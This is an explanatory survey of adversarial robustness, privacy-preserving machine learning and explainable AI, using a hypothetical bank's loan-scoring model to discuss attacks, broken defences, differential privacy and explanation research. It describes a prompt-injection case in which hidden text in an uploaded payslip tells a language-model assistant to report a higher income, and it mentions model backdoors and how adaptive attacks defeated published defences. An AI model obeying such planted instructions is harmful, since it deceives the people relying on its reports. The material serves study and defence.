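# Adversarial robustness, privacy-preserving machine learning and explainable AI: laboratory results and deployed systems

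## What robustness, privacy and explanation mean, and what counts as deployment

Machine learning is the practice of fitting a program's behaviour to data instead of writing its rules by hand. The resulting model takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and returns an output, such as a label or a score. Three research fields deal with weaknesses that these models have and ordinary software lacks. Adversarial robustness is the study of models that stay correct when someone deliberately alters their inputs. Privacy-preserving machine learning aims to learn from personal data without exposing it. Explainable AI aims to explain a model's outputs to the people who build it, use it or are affected by its decisions. Each field has produced methods with exact definitions and sometimes proofs, but few deployed products carry the guarantees described in the research papers.

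### A loan-scoring model

A hypothetical bank that lends to households has records of what it knew about each past customer when they applied, such as income, debts and payment history, and whether they repaid. It uses these records to fit a model that scores new applications, and it lends to applicants who score above a threshold.

An applicant who is likely to default wants a better score than an honest application would earn him. A past customer whose record helped to fit the model does not want strangers to learn from the model that she once fell behind on her payments. A refused applicant wants to know why he was refused.

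None of them deals with the model alone. Before it runs, other software reads the form, fetches a credit report and converts everything into numbers. Afterwards there may be a fraud check, a loan officer who looks at borderline cases, and a letter. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) start from the premise that a model is one component of a larger system and that some inputs never reach a model, as when a network monitor catches a known attack by its signature. A deployed system is the complete product or service in real use. A model with a high score on public test data is not one, and neither is a trial whose outputs nobody acts on. Results for a model alone may not hold for the deployed system, because an altered application that fools the model may still fail the fraud check, and a forged payslip may get a loan approved without any attack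 on the model's mathematics.

### Robustness: small changes that add up

Write an application as a list of numbers x, the correct answer (will this person repay?) as y, and the model's fitted parameters as θ. A loss function L measures how wrong the model's output is. The adversarial example is then x + d, where d solves this problem:

maximise L(θ, x + d, y) over all changes d in which no input moves by more than r

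*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the problem this general form. Training a robust model means choosing θ so that even the worst permitted change to an input does little harm. The number r limits how much the attacker can change the input. In work on images, researchers usually set r so small that a person sees no difference. The term "adversarial example" is often used more loosely than the formula suggests, for any input that someone has altered so that the model gets it wrong, whether or not a worse alteration exists.

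For a large neural network, finding the true maximum is hard. Attack programs search for it, but Mądry and colleagues point out that one can never be sure a given attack has found the worst case, so a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. Certified robustness is stronger because it requires a proof that no change smaller than a stated size can alter a given prediction.

Small changes can be enough because their effects add up across many inputs. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and the applicant raises every input with a positive weight by 0.05 and lowers every input with a negative weight by 0.05. Each change adds 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 to his score, and all 1,000 together add 0.5. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the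 general rule that the shift equals the permitted change per input, times the average size of a weight, times the number of inputs. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even if the permitted change to each one stays the same.

Whether 0.5 is a large change depends on how widely scores vary. Suppose the bank has scaled every input so that its standard deviation across customers is 1, and that the inputs vary independently. The standard deviation of the score is then √1,000 × 0.01, or about 0.32. So by moving each input a twentieth of a standard deviation, the applicant has moved his score about 1.6 standard deviations, which would lift an average applicant above roughly 94% of customers. If each input instead moved up or down by 0.05 at random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the score would typically move by only about 0.016. This is why a model can cope well with noisy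 data and still fail under attack.

The same arithmetic yields a certificate. At r = 0.05, no permitted change can move this score by more than 0.5, so a decision is safe if its score is 0.6 from the threshold but not if it is 0.4 away.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they moved each pixel by a quarter of the range from white to black. They argued that neural networks fail for the same reason, because designers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. From this idea they developed a one-step attack that computes the direction in which each input raises the loss, then moves every input by r in that direction. A neural network trained on handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

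The attack clearly works, but the explanation is less well supported for deep networks. It assumes that an image and its altered version lie in a region where the network behaves as one linear function. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that they did not, and that the network departed from linearity more often along the direction of the attack than along a random one. The sum of many small pushes describes the loan model above exactly, but is at best a rough description of a deep network.

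### What the attacker knows and can do

The applicant could choose his changes only because he knew the sign of every weight. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design. In a black-box attack, he knows little or nothing about how the model works, though he may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Researchers study white-box attacks to see how a system performs against the worst possible opponent, not because they expect most attackers to know so much.

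A bank employee who copies the model file has white-box access. An applicant who submits one form and gets a refusal a week later has very limited black-box access, while a broker who files hundreds of applications and compares the outcomes learns much more. A black-box attacker can also train a separate model on similar data and develop an attack against it. That attack often works on the bank's model too, because models of different designs tend to fail on the same altered inputs.

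A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Apruzzese and colleagues list four elements: goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. A claim that a model is "robust" means little if these are unspecified or if the attacks used to test it ignored the defence. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, and Vassilev and colleagues call for evaluation against strong adaptive attacks.

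The standard definition can be an awkward fit, as the loan case shows. Few applicants can change a thousand inputs by 0.05 each. An applicant cannot alter the payment history that a credit bureau holds, but he can overstate his income by half, which is a large change to a single input and lies outside any guarantee for small ones. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) raised the objection in general terms in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, after studying, with full access, deployed systems that had millions of users. They wrote that most of the attackers who matter cannot make tiny changes to a model's inputs and are not restricted to tiny changes either. An applicant who raises his score by paying off a credit card has also changed an input, but he may now be a better risk, in which case the new score is not an error.

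The definition is even harder to apply to language models. Suppose the bank adds a language-model assistant that reads uploaded payslips and letters. An applicant could hide white text in a document, instructing the assistant to report a higher income. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, instructions hidden in material that a language model reads divert it from its user's request. There is no natural r here, because the attacker can write whatever fits on the page. The possible harm also depends on the rest of the system, since Vassilev and colleagues include the compromise of other resources connected to the model.

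### Privacy: what a model reveals about its data

The past customer is worried about membership inference, which means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. Someone who already has her details can submit them and check whether the model fits her case unusually well. If the bank fitted this model only to customers who had fallen behind, finding her in the data reveals that she fell behind, which she wants to keep private.

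Differential privacy puts a limit on any such inference. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. Let A be a procedure with some randomness in it, in this case the whole training run, and let its output be the finished model. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every set S of possible outputs,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

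If the customer's record is included, the probability of any result she fears is at most exp(ε) times what it would have been without her record, plus a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. When both are zero, the output does not depend on the data, so the model is useless.

An old survey technique illustrates the definition. Suppose the bank wants to know what share of its customers have ever concealed a debt. Each customer tosses a coin in private. If it lands tails, she answers truthfully. If it lands heads, she tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A customer who has concealed a debt says "yes" with probability 3/4, and one who has not says "yes" with probability 1/4. If two datasets differ in one person's true answer, the ratio of probabilities is at most 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, and δ is zero. A single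 "yes" does not prove that the customer has concealed a debt, but the bank can still estimate the true share by doubling the fraction of "yes" answers and subtracting one half.

If an observer initially thinks the customer's record is equally likely to be in the data or not, then with δ at zero, seeing the model can raise the observer's confidence that it was there to at most 52.5% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1, and 99.995% for ε = 10. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) reports that analysts usually keep ε below 1 for simple statistics such as an average, but deep learning practitioners usually accept values up to 10. At ε = 10, the formula alone guarantees almost nothing, so any reassurance has to come from evidence that real attackers do much worse than the worst case.

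The allowance δ can also permit a serious privacy breach. A procedure that published each customer's full file with probability δ would satisfy the definition, even at ε = 0. With 100,000 customers and δ at one in 100,000, it would expose one person on average, so δ has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. Ponomareva and colleagues write that the usual methods, which add noise drawn from a bell curve, do not fail in this way, because when the stated bound breaks, a somewhat looser one still holds.

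These guarantees depend on what counts as a "record", the privacy unit. If the bank protects each loan at ε = 1 and a customer has taken out five, the guarantee for her whole history is a weaker ε = 5. The unit is harder to choose for text, because one person's secret may appear in other people's messages.

Differential privacy also does not hide general patterns. If restaurant workers in the data default on loans more often, a waiter gets a lower credit score whether or not his own record was included.

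Protecting data while a computer works on it is a different problem from limiting what the trained model reveals, though people often confuse the two. Suppose three banks want to train a joint model without showing one another their customers' files. In federated learning, each bank trains on its own records and sends only model updates to a central server. Cryptographic methods go further and let parties compute on data they cannot read. Both approaches limit what those running the computation can see, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that the resulting model can still leak information about its training data to anyone who queries it. Conversely, if a bank trained with differential privacy on an unencrypted file, the guarantee for the released model would hold, but an employee could still steal the file.

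### Explanation: a rule, or an account of one

The bank can answer the refused applicant in two ways. One is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its rule directly. For example, a ten-item scorecard adds points for steady employment and subtracts points for each missed payment, and the bank approves the loan at 60 points or more. The applicant can add up her own 52 points and see which items left her short of 60.

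The other way is to use whichever model predicts best, perhaps several hundred decision trees or a neural network, and then apply a separate method to explain its outputs. This is called post-hoc explanation. Attribution methods, a common kind, divide the credit for an output among the inputs. The bank's letter might then name high card balances as the main reason for refusal.

This explanation may not match what the model computed, and the degree to which it does is called its faithfulness. One check is to set the card balances to zero and run the model again. If the result is still a refusal, the explanation may be wrong, or something else in the application may have been enough for refusal on its own. The scorecard doesn't need this check because the applicant reads the same rule that produced the score.

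A simple formula does not make a model interpretable. A linear model with 1,000 inputs fits on one line, but nobody can take in a thousand small contributions. A letter that listed the top four would leave out nearly everything that determined the score. The model would need a summary, which would raise the same doubts about omissions as a summary of a more complex model.

An explanation can also be faithful without being useful to the person reading it. An auditor may want to know whether the model relies on a legally protected characteristic, while an engineer is looking for faults. The applicant mostly wants to know what she could change. If she is told "Your oldest account is too recent", the explanation may be accurate, but all she can do is wait.

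### Three different gaps

When people complain that this research does not reach real products, they can mean quite different things.

Methods sometimes fail outside the conditions in which they were tested. Evtimov and colleagues argue that defences for individual models have not substantially improved the security of real systems, because deployment often violates the assumptions behind these defences. For example, a guarantee that covers only small changes to the input would not protect a bank from applicants who lie about their income by large amounts.

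Sometimes a method works but few organisations use it. In March 2025 NIST described differential privacy as relatively mature and said that a lack of standards can hamper its adoption. It gave the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody can re-identify a person in a database, when buyers have no consistent way to judge that claim.

An organisation can also use a method without achieving its purpose. A bank might train with differential privacy at an ε so large that the formal limit on privacy loss offers little protection, or send all refused applicants reasons they can neither understand nor act on. To outsiders, both would look like successful adoption.

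Evidence that would settle one of these complaints often has no bearing on the others. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies in which most participants did not know how to respond to questions about attacks on machine learning. That is good evidence of neglect, but it cannot show whether the available defences would have worked, or whether the companies faced attackers that such defences would help against. The remedies also differ. Technical failure requires better methods, while standards, tools or money may help where a sound method goes unused. If a method misses its purpose, someone needs to re-examine what that purpose was.

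There are three views of the problem. The first is that the methods are not yet reliable enough to deploy. Its supporters can cite Vassilev and colleagues, who describe a history of published defences that stronger attacks later broke. The second, which Apruzzese and colleagues and Evtimov and colleagues largely share, is that researchers have worked on the wrong problems, refining defences against attacks that few real systems face. The third is that companies underinvest in these protections because they pay for them while much of the benefit goes to others, and that public money should fill the gap.

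## The view that the methods are not yet reliable enough to deploy

Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr, Milad Nasr and their co-authors have spent years breaking defences that other researchers had published. Their experience supports the view that when a paper reports that a defence works, the usual reason is that it was tested too weakly. If that is right, companies can honestly guarantee little yet, which would explain why robust and private products are scarce and adoption is slow. A bank that bought such a defence because of its published score would stop worrying about attacks even though it might be no safer than before.

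### Defences that hid the gradient

The standard attack on an image classifier repeats the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues many times in smaller steps, keeping the total change within r at each step. Every step depends on the gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel changes. By 2018 most researchers tested their defences with this attack, and some seemed to withstand it.

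Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined all nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand a white-box attacker but offered no proof. Seven relied on depriving the attack of a usable gradient. The team defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the limits on the attacker that each original paper had set. Four of the seven, tested on their own, classified no images correctly under attack.

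A defence can hide the gradient without removing the weakness, as the loan model shows. Suppose the bank rounds every income to the nearest thousand before entering it into the model. Adding one dollar to an income now almost never changes the score, so the measured slope is zero, and a program that follows slopes has no direction to move in. But anyone who changes the inputs by enough to alter the rounded values can fool the model about as easily as before. Athalye and colleagues ran altered inputs through the whole system but computed the slopes as if steps of this kind were absent. Because such a step barely changes its input, these slopes are roughly right, and following them repeatedly leads to an adversarial example. When some of the other defences altered the image at random, the team averaged the gradient over many random draws.

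The flaw is often visible in a defence's own test results. An attacker who can change an image without limit should always succeed, because they can replace the whole picture. Attacks should also succeed more often when they take many steps instead of one, and when the attacker has full access to the model. If the results don't follow these patterns, the attack is malfunctioning, and its failure is not evidence that the defence works.

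The remaining two defences trained the model on adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims that Mądry and colleagues had made for their version of this method. But that version classified only 47% of a standard set of small photographs correctly when the attacker could change each pixel by up to about 3% of its range. An ordinary network classifies about 95% of the unaltered photographs correctly.

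### Better tests, same result

Researchers responded by testing defences against adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defence papers doing so rose from near zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then got past all thirteen of the recent defences they picked from three leading conferences.

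Almost all of those papers had included adaptive tests, but the tests often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. One of the thirteen defences, published in 2020, still used a component designed to hide the gradient.

Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that reviewers had accepted and that illustrated different ideas, which makes it less likely that they picked only easy targets. They reported the result for every defence they had initially selected. The researchers behind all but one of the thirteen defences acknowledged that the attack worked, and those behind the remaining one did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues set out only to push accuracy below the published figure, and they allow that some versions of these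 techniques may help. For most of the defences, however, accuracy under attack fell to that of an undefended model.

Competent people keep overrating their own defences partly because random testing can easily miss rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, consider a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. An attacker searches for the failure instead of sampling at random, and can use it repeatedly once he has found it.

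Testing against a fixed list of known attacks is a poor substitute for that search. Each attack is on the list because it beat some earlier system, and the defence's designers have usually seen the list and may have trained on it. A defence that stops 99 of 100 listed attacks scores 99%, but an attacker can get in by trying all hundred, or may invent a new one. The designer therefore has to show that no attack works. Certified robustness does this by proof, but only for the inputs and the size of change that the proof covers.

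### Privacy that holds on average

Differential privacy usually makes models less accurate, so researchers have proposed heuristic defences that offer no proof of privacy but seem, in tests, to stop membership inference. In the usual test, an attacker guesses whether each record was in the training data, using a threshold that wrongly flags at most 0.1% of non-members. The test then measures the share of members the attacker correctly identifies. On an undefended image classifier, that share was 4%.

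In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) computed the same figure separately for each image, using 20,000 trained models. For the most exposed image, the attacker succeeded 99.9% of the time. The exposed images were mislabelled or odd, such as a boat on land. In the bank's data, the customer at risk would be the one with a very unusual history, and her exposure would barely change an average over thousands of customers who resemble one another.

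Aerni and colleagues show how badly an average can mislead by describing an absurd defence that protects everyone except one chosen person and reveals whether she is in the data. With 50,000 records, an attacker's measured success rate could exceed the false positive rate by at most 0.002 percentage points. Adding more records would shrink this gap further without protecting her.

They then re-tested five real heuristic defences. They planted 500 records in the training data, built to resemble the most exposed ones, and adapted the attack to the defence where needed. Measured leakage was between 2 and more than 50 times higher than in the usual test. One defence, which trains its final model only on synthetic images, had looked like one of the most private of the five, but the attacker identified 72.2% of the planted records, the second-worst result.

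Another defence came with a partial proof that querying its ensemble of models about a single record reveals nothing about whether that record was in the training data. The proof did not cover near-duplicates. When a mislabelled image had a near-duplicate in the training set, the attacker's success rate rose from 13.8% to 52.7%.

The most important comparison for deployment was with differentially private training. Aerni and colleagues reduced the noise it adds until its accuracy matched that of the heuristic defences, which left ε in the thousands and made the formal guarantee meaningless. The most private of the five heuristics still leaked ten times as much as the differentially private training did. They tested only one image dataset, so the exact ratios may not carry over to loan records, but the flaw in averaging does not depend on the dataset.

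The leak may not be dangerous in practice. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, conclude that such attacks are a weak threat under realistic conditions, and that judging models by them leads developers to sacrifice usefulness for needlessly strong protection. The attacker in the 2024 re-tests could train 63 comparison models on nearly the same data as the target, which few outsiders could do against a bank's model. This is a reason to doubt that the exposed customer will come to harm, but it doesn't support a developer's claim that the defence protects her.

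### Language models are harder to test

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions re-tested 12 defences for language models. Most of the original evaluations had found near-zero attack success, but the group defeated most of the defences more than 90% of the time. They think such defences are tested less well against adaptive attacks than image defences were a decade earlier, because many developers have gone back to using fixed lists of old attacks.

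Better habits alone may not fix this. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. An image classifier is wrong when it returns the wrong label, but testing whether a model produces harmful text requires someone to decide what counts as harmful. Researchers usually use a second language model as the judge, and it makes mistakes too. A defence that filters text in much the same way as the judge can get a near-perfect score and still fail wherever the judge fails. Gradients are also much less useful on text, so skilled people still find stronger attacks than programs do, and testing with them is expensive. Companies also change their models without notice, so another team often cannot repeat a result.

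Privacy tests have similar problems. A model may know a novel's plot from reviews without having trained on the book, which makes it harder to tell whether the book was in the training data. Retraining the model without a record would cleanly measure what that record contributes, but this is too expensive for a large language model. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) identifies biases in common substitutes for retraining. If testers include many records at random in a single training run, the records affect one another's results. If they instead compare training data with outside material collected later, the two groups may differ for reasons unrelated to training.

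Rando and colleagues also set out a more hopeful reading. The work may look harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones, and newer models do seem harder to attack than their predecessors. Rando and colleagues reply that progress on typical failures is not progress on the worst case. Both matter for a bank's assistant, but the bank can't infer one from the other.

Work from 2026 mostly supports the critics' objections to fixed tests. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing defences against prompt injection, found that defences that succeed on one benchmark often fail on others. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that some of the defences that did best on fixed tests let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks. The fixed tests covered 420 cases, while the adaptive tests covered only 40 that were chosen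 because they were vulnerable, so the true gap is probably smaller. In *AutoDojo* (2026), one defence cut the success of a fixed attack to zero on every model, but usefulness fell most where protection looked strongest. Automatically generated adaptive attacks succeeded at least some of the time against most of the defences that had suppressed the fixed attack.

Automation would make thorough testing practical, but Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could break image defences. One agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. A stronger model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. These figures date from March 2025 and are a poor guide to current models, but they show that success on exercises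 predicts little about success on real code.

When an automated attack fails, the result is also hard to interpret. *RAISED* (2026), an October paper proposing a defence for language-model agents, reports that an adaptive attack program made no headway against most of the systems tested. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and claims protection only against fixed attacks. Critics have asked for this restraint, but a prospective buyer still does not know how the defence would fare against a determined attacker.

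Stronger attacks would not expose every error. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) found that a guardrail's measured benefit could be statistically significant in three of four test conditions or in none, depending only on which text filled an internal slot during scoring. The attack, prompts, defence and judge stayed the same.

### Attackers with limited budgets

All of this assumes a strong attacker. A loan applicant who submits one form and waits a week for an answer can't compute gradients and won't train 63 models. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested nine defences against black-box attackers of varying strength to see whether defences that fall to a white-box attacker might still work against a weaker one. A defence that stops the fraudsters a bank actually faces may be good enough for the bank, even if Carlini could break it.

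The critics answer with Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing rule in computer security. It dates from 1883 and tells designers to assume that the opponent knows how the system works. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may keep something secret, as cryptographers do with keys, provided the secret is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A trained model meets neither condition well, because retraining can be expensive and a patient attacker can learn a good deal from the model's answers.

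Nasr and colleagues apply the same reasoning to computing power, and would not call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors could break it in 24 hours. Cryptography also assumes that attackers have limited computing power, but breaking a good cipher would take more computation than current technology can deliver. The critics do not insist on proof. Aerni and colleagues point out that widely used ciphers have no theoretical guarantee. These ciphers are trusted because known attacks on them have failed, whereas few machine-learning defences have withstood known attacks.

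This is a good answer to anyone selling a guarantee, but a weaker one to a bank that wants one more obstacle for fraudsters, because Nasr and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how hard each defence is to break. That bank might want to buy a defence that lengthens an attack from an hour to a month, but a success rate obtained with a nearly unlimited budget doesn't show which defences do so. Carlini and colleagues themselves say that a defence meant for security should model a realistic attacker, and that where attacks are rare and errors do little harm, any loss of ordinary accuracy may outweigh the benefit of a defence.

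Companies have moved towards layers of partial defences whose details they keep private. Rando and colleagues grant that this approach protects users from harmful content, but they worry that the secrecy prevents outsiders from testing the layers properly, so a weakness may go unnoticed until someone malicious finds it.

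## The view that research is aimed at the wrong problems

Critics of current research say that companies might have little use for even an unbreakable defence. In their view, better versions of today's methods would still go unused, because these methods guard against attacks that few real attackers attempt, or produce explanations that nobody acts on.

### Fraud without gradients

Apruzzese and colleagues, who include staff of Meta and two security companies, describe how Facebook fights spam. Researchers usually assume that a spammer sends posts to one classifier, sees which get through and adjusts the rest. At Facebook that classifier is the last of four layers. The first three check for automated scripts, for fake or stolen accounts, and for behaviour that ordinary users don't show, such as acting very fast. A program that submits thousands of slightly different posts to find the classifier's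 weak spots is an automated script, so the first layer tends to stop it. A spammer whose post disappears usually can't tell which layer caught it, and the same post may get a different response next time. This is an insider's account of how the system works, and it doesn't measure how many spammers get through.

The group also looked for adversarial examples among real phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022, a commercial detector that judges pages by their appearance analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs and passed 9,174 uncertain cases to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 possible adversarial examples. The phishers had changed the lettering of the company's name in 25, blurred the logo in 23, cropped it or other parts of the page in 20, and left the name out in 16. Such tricks stop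 software from reading the text in an image, and phishers have used them for decades. They have little in common with gradient-based attacks, although the researchers concede that nobody can prove how an image was made just by looking at it.

The sample has a serious weakness because it includes only pages the detector was uncertain about. A fully successful attack would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would be left out. The study therefore shows how partly successful phishers work, but it can't rule out more skilled ones.

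Data from a 2021 contest show why attackers might prefer simple methods. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same to a visitor but fooled seven detectors. Four teams fooled all seven detectors with all ten pages, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack in queries, but this leaves out skilled labour. The fourth-place team used about 30 times as many queries as the winners, but it probably ran an automated program that needed little human effort. The winners were two security scientists who drew on detailed knowledge of how web pages work and submitted their last entry on day 42. A single contestant, who came third, had finished by day 12. The winners were partly waiting to see how their rivals did, so they worked for less than the full six weeks.

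Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, made a similar point in an online discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote. He argued that the expensive part for a criminal business is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious common mark, rather than computing an adversarial example. He also asked why his company should prioritize adversarial examples when plenty of more common attacks already get past detection.

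Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% considered only deep learning, although many companies keep their data in tables and may use simpler models. Images featured in 63% of the papers, and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. One in five included experiments on a real system, and 27% never mentioned cost. The review also found encouraging signs, such as a growing number of papers about attackers with limited knowledge or a limited number of queries.

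### What outsiders can reach

A few cases can't show whether Facebook or one phishing detector is typical. Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, asking what outsiders could see or change in the respondents' systems. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024) compares the answers with the assumptions behind six kinds of attack.

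Only 4.1% of respondents described a system open to white-box evasion, where an outsider has the model and can submit inputs to it. Another 34.6% let outsiders submit inputs but kept the model private. Attacks on such systems usually need many queries, so their feasibility depends partly on how many a company permits. The table lists the survey answers beside the fewest queries that each of eleven published black-box attacks needed.

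| Queries an outsider may submit | Share of respondents | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the attacks need a number of queries in a range that fewer than 5% of respondents reported, and Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers assume impractical numbers of queries. However, comparing attacks and systems range by range exaggerates the mismatch, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows a million. About 24% of respondents permitted more than 1,000 queries or set no limit. Systems that allow fewer than 100 queries have received the least research, and only two of the eleven attacks would be possible on them.

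Poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, shows a similar pattern. In 13 of 16 papers the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the data, but 71.6% of respondents said outsiders had no access to their training data. Some of that data still came from public sources, where an attacker could have tampered with it earlier. Nearly half of respondents (48.1%) also took models others had built and trained them further on their own data. Such a model may already contain a backdoor, a hidden response to a pattern the attacker chose.

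Real systems also tend to have fewer inputs than those in the literature. Just over half of respondents worked with between 10 and 1,000 inputs per record, far fewer than the pixels in a typical research photograph. An attack that makes many small changes gets weaker as the number of inputs falls. The attack that lifted an average loan applicant above about 94% of customers with 1,000 inputs would lift him above only about 64% with 50. Grosse and colleagues know of no thorough study of security for models with few inputs and many training records.

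Each of the six attacks was possible against at least some respondents, so the survey does not show that the attacks are irrelevant. Membership inference, for example, normally requires the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs, which 37.3% of respondents gave to outsiders. Grosse and colleagues therefore want researchers to keep studying these attacks but assume weaker attackers. Their respondents came through personal contacts, LinkedIn and online groups, and about three quarters worked for companies based in Europe or North America. Respondents could report only the access they knew about, so the true exposure may be greater.

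### When a robust model is worth its cost

A company whose model outsiders can attack still has to decide whether to make it robust. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, offer a break-even calculation. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that a robust model gives up. Assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model errs on attacks no more often than on other inputs. The ordinary model's error rate is then (1 − p)(1 − A) + p, and the robust model's is 1 − A + z. If all errors cost the same, the two models do equally well when

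z = p × A

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust model is worth having only if its accuracy stays above 94.05%. This calculation assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model and none fools the robust one. Those assumptions favour the robust model, since in practice some attacks on ordinary models fail and some on robust models succeed. Any extra cost of training weakens the case for robustness further.

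But the errors may not cost the same. A borrower who defaults may repay part of the loan later, or a court may order him to. A fraudster can move the money abroad, where the bank will never recover it. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even point becomes

z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

In the same example, the bank could accept losing about 8.7 percentage points of accuracy if k is 10, and about 48 if k is 100. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs may differ by orders of magnitude. Their advice that most companies should not build robust models therefore depends heavily on how much damage an attack does, as well as how rare attacks are.

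It also depends on whether the company has cheaper ways to make attacks rarer. It could require a credit card or a hardware key to use the model, which makes repeated attempts expensive and easier to trace. Regular retraining shortens the time an attack keeps working. If staff check a random sample of decisions by hand, the company can also estimate p, without which the calculation is guesswork. To guard against poisoning, it can attach a cryptographic signature to each training record and its label, so that it can detect any later change. Fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a tax office's face recognition in a $77 million fraud. Raff and colleagues suggested responding with in-person registration and a cryptographic key rather than a better face model.

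The likelihoods in their risk assessment rest largely on their judgement, and some look too low. For example, they rate poisoning by an outsider as unrealistic. But signatures on the bank's own records wouldn't reveal a backdoor in a model the bank had downloaded, and the survey suggests that adapting other people's models is common.

They also make exceptions to their advice, recommending robust models for the highest-risk uses at governments, banks and other financial institutions, and successful companies whose models customers build into their own products. They see few alternatives to robust models for antivirus software, because anyone can buy a copy and take it apart. The hypothetical bank should therefore consider robustness, but it should first find out which of its models an attacker would want to fool.

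### Explanations without a stated purpose

Explanation research usually has no attacker, so the criticism is different. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, argue that researchers develop methods before settling what an explanation is for, who will use it and how to judge it. One of their examples is a heat map that correctly marks a lesion on a breast scan. If the radiologist has already found the lesion and needs to know how dangerous it is, marking it more precisely won't help her.

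One study used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. According to the model's answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and 11% included a user study. More than half (56%) claimed to test faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the workings of the model being explained. Researchers therefore check explanations against that model far more often than with the people who are supposed to use them.

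The labelling is less reliable than these figures suggest. The team checked 25 randomly chosen answers by hand and agreed with the language model on 22 of them (88%). That sample is too small to give a reliable error rate for any one question, and errors matter most where the reported share is low. If the language model wrongly answered "yes" for one paper in nine, it would report 11% even if no paper had met the criterion. Errors this frequent seem unlikely for user studies, because researchers who run one normally report it plainly. Whether a paper contains a formal definition is more open to judgement, and the share that did ranged from 7% to 16% across six conference years. The finding that most papers propose new methods would hold even with a fairly high error rate.

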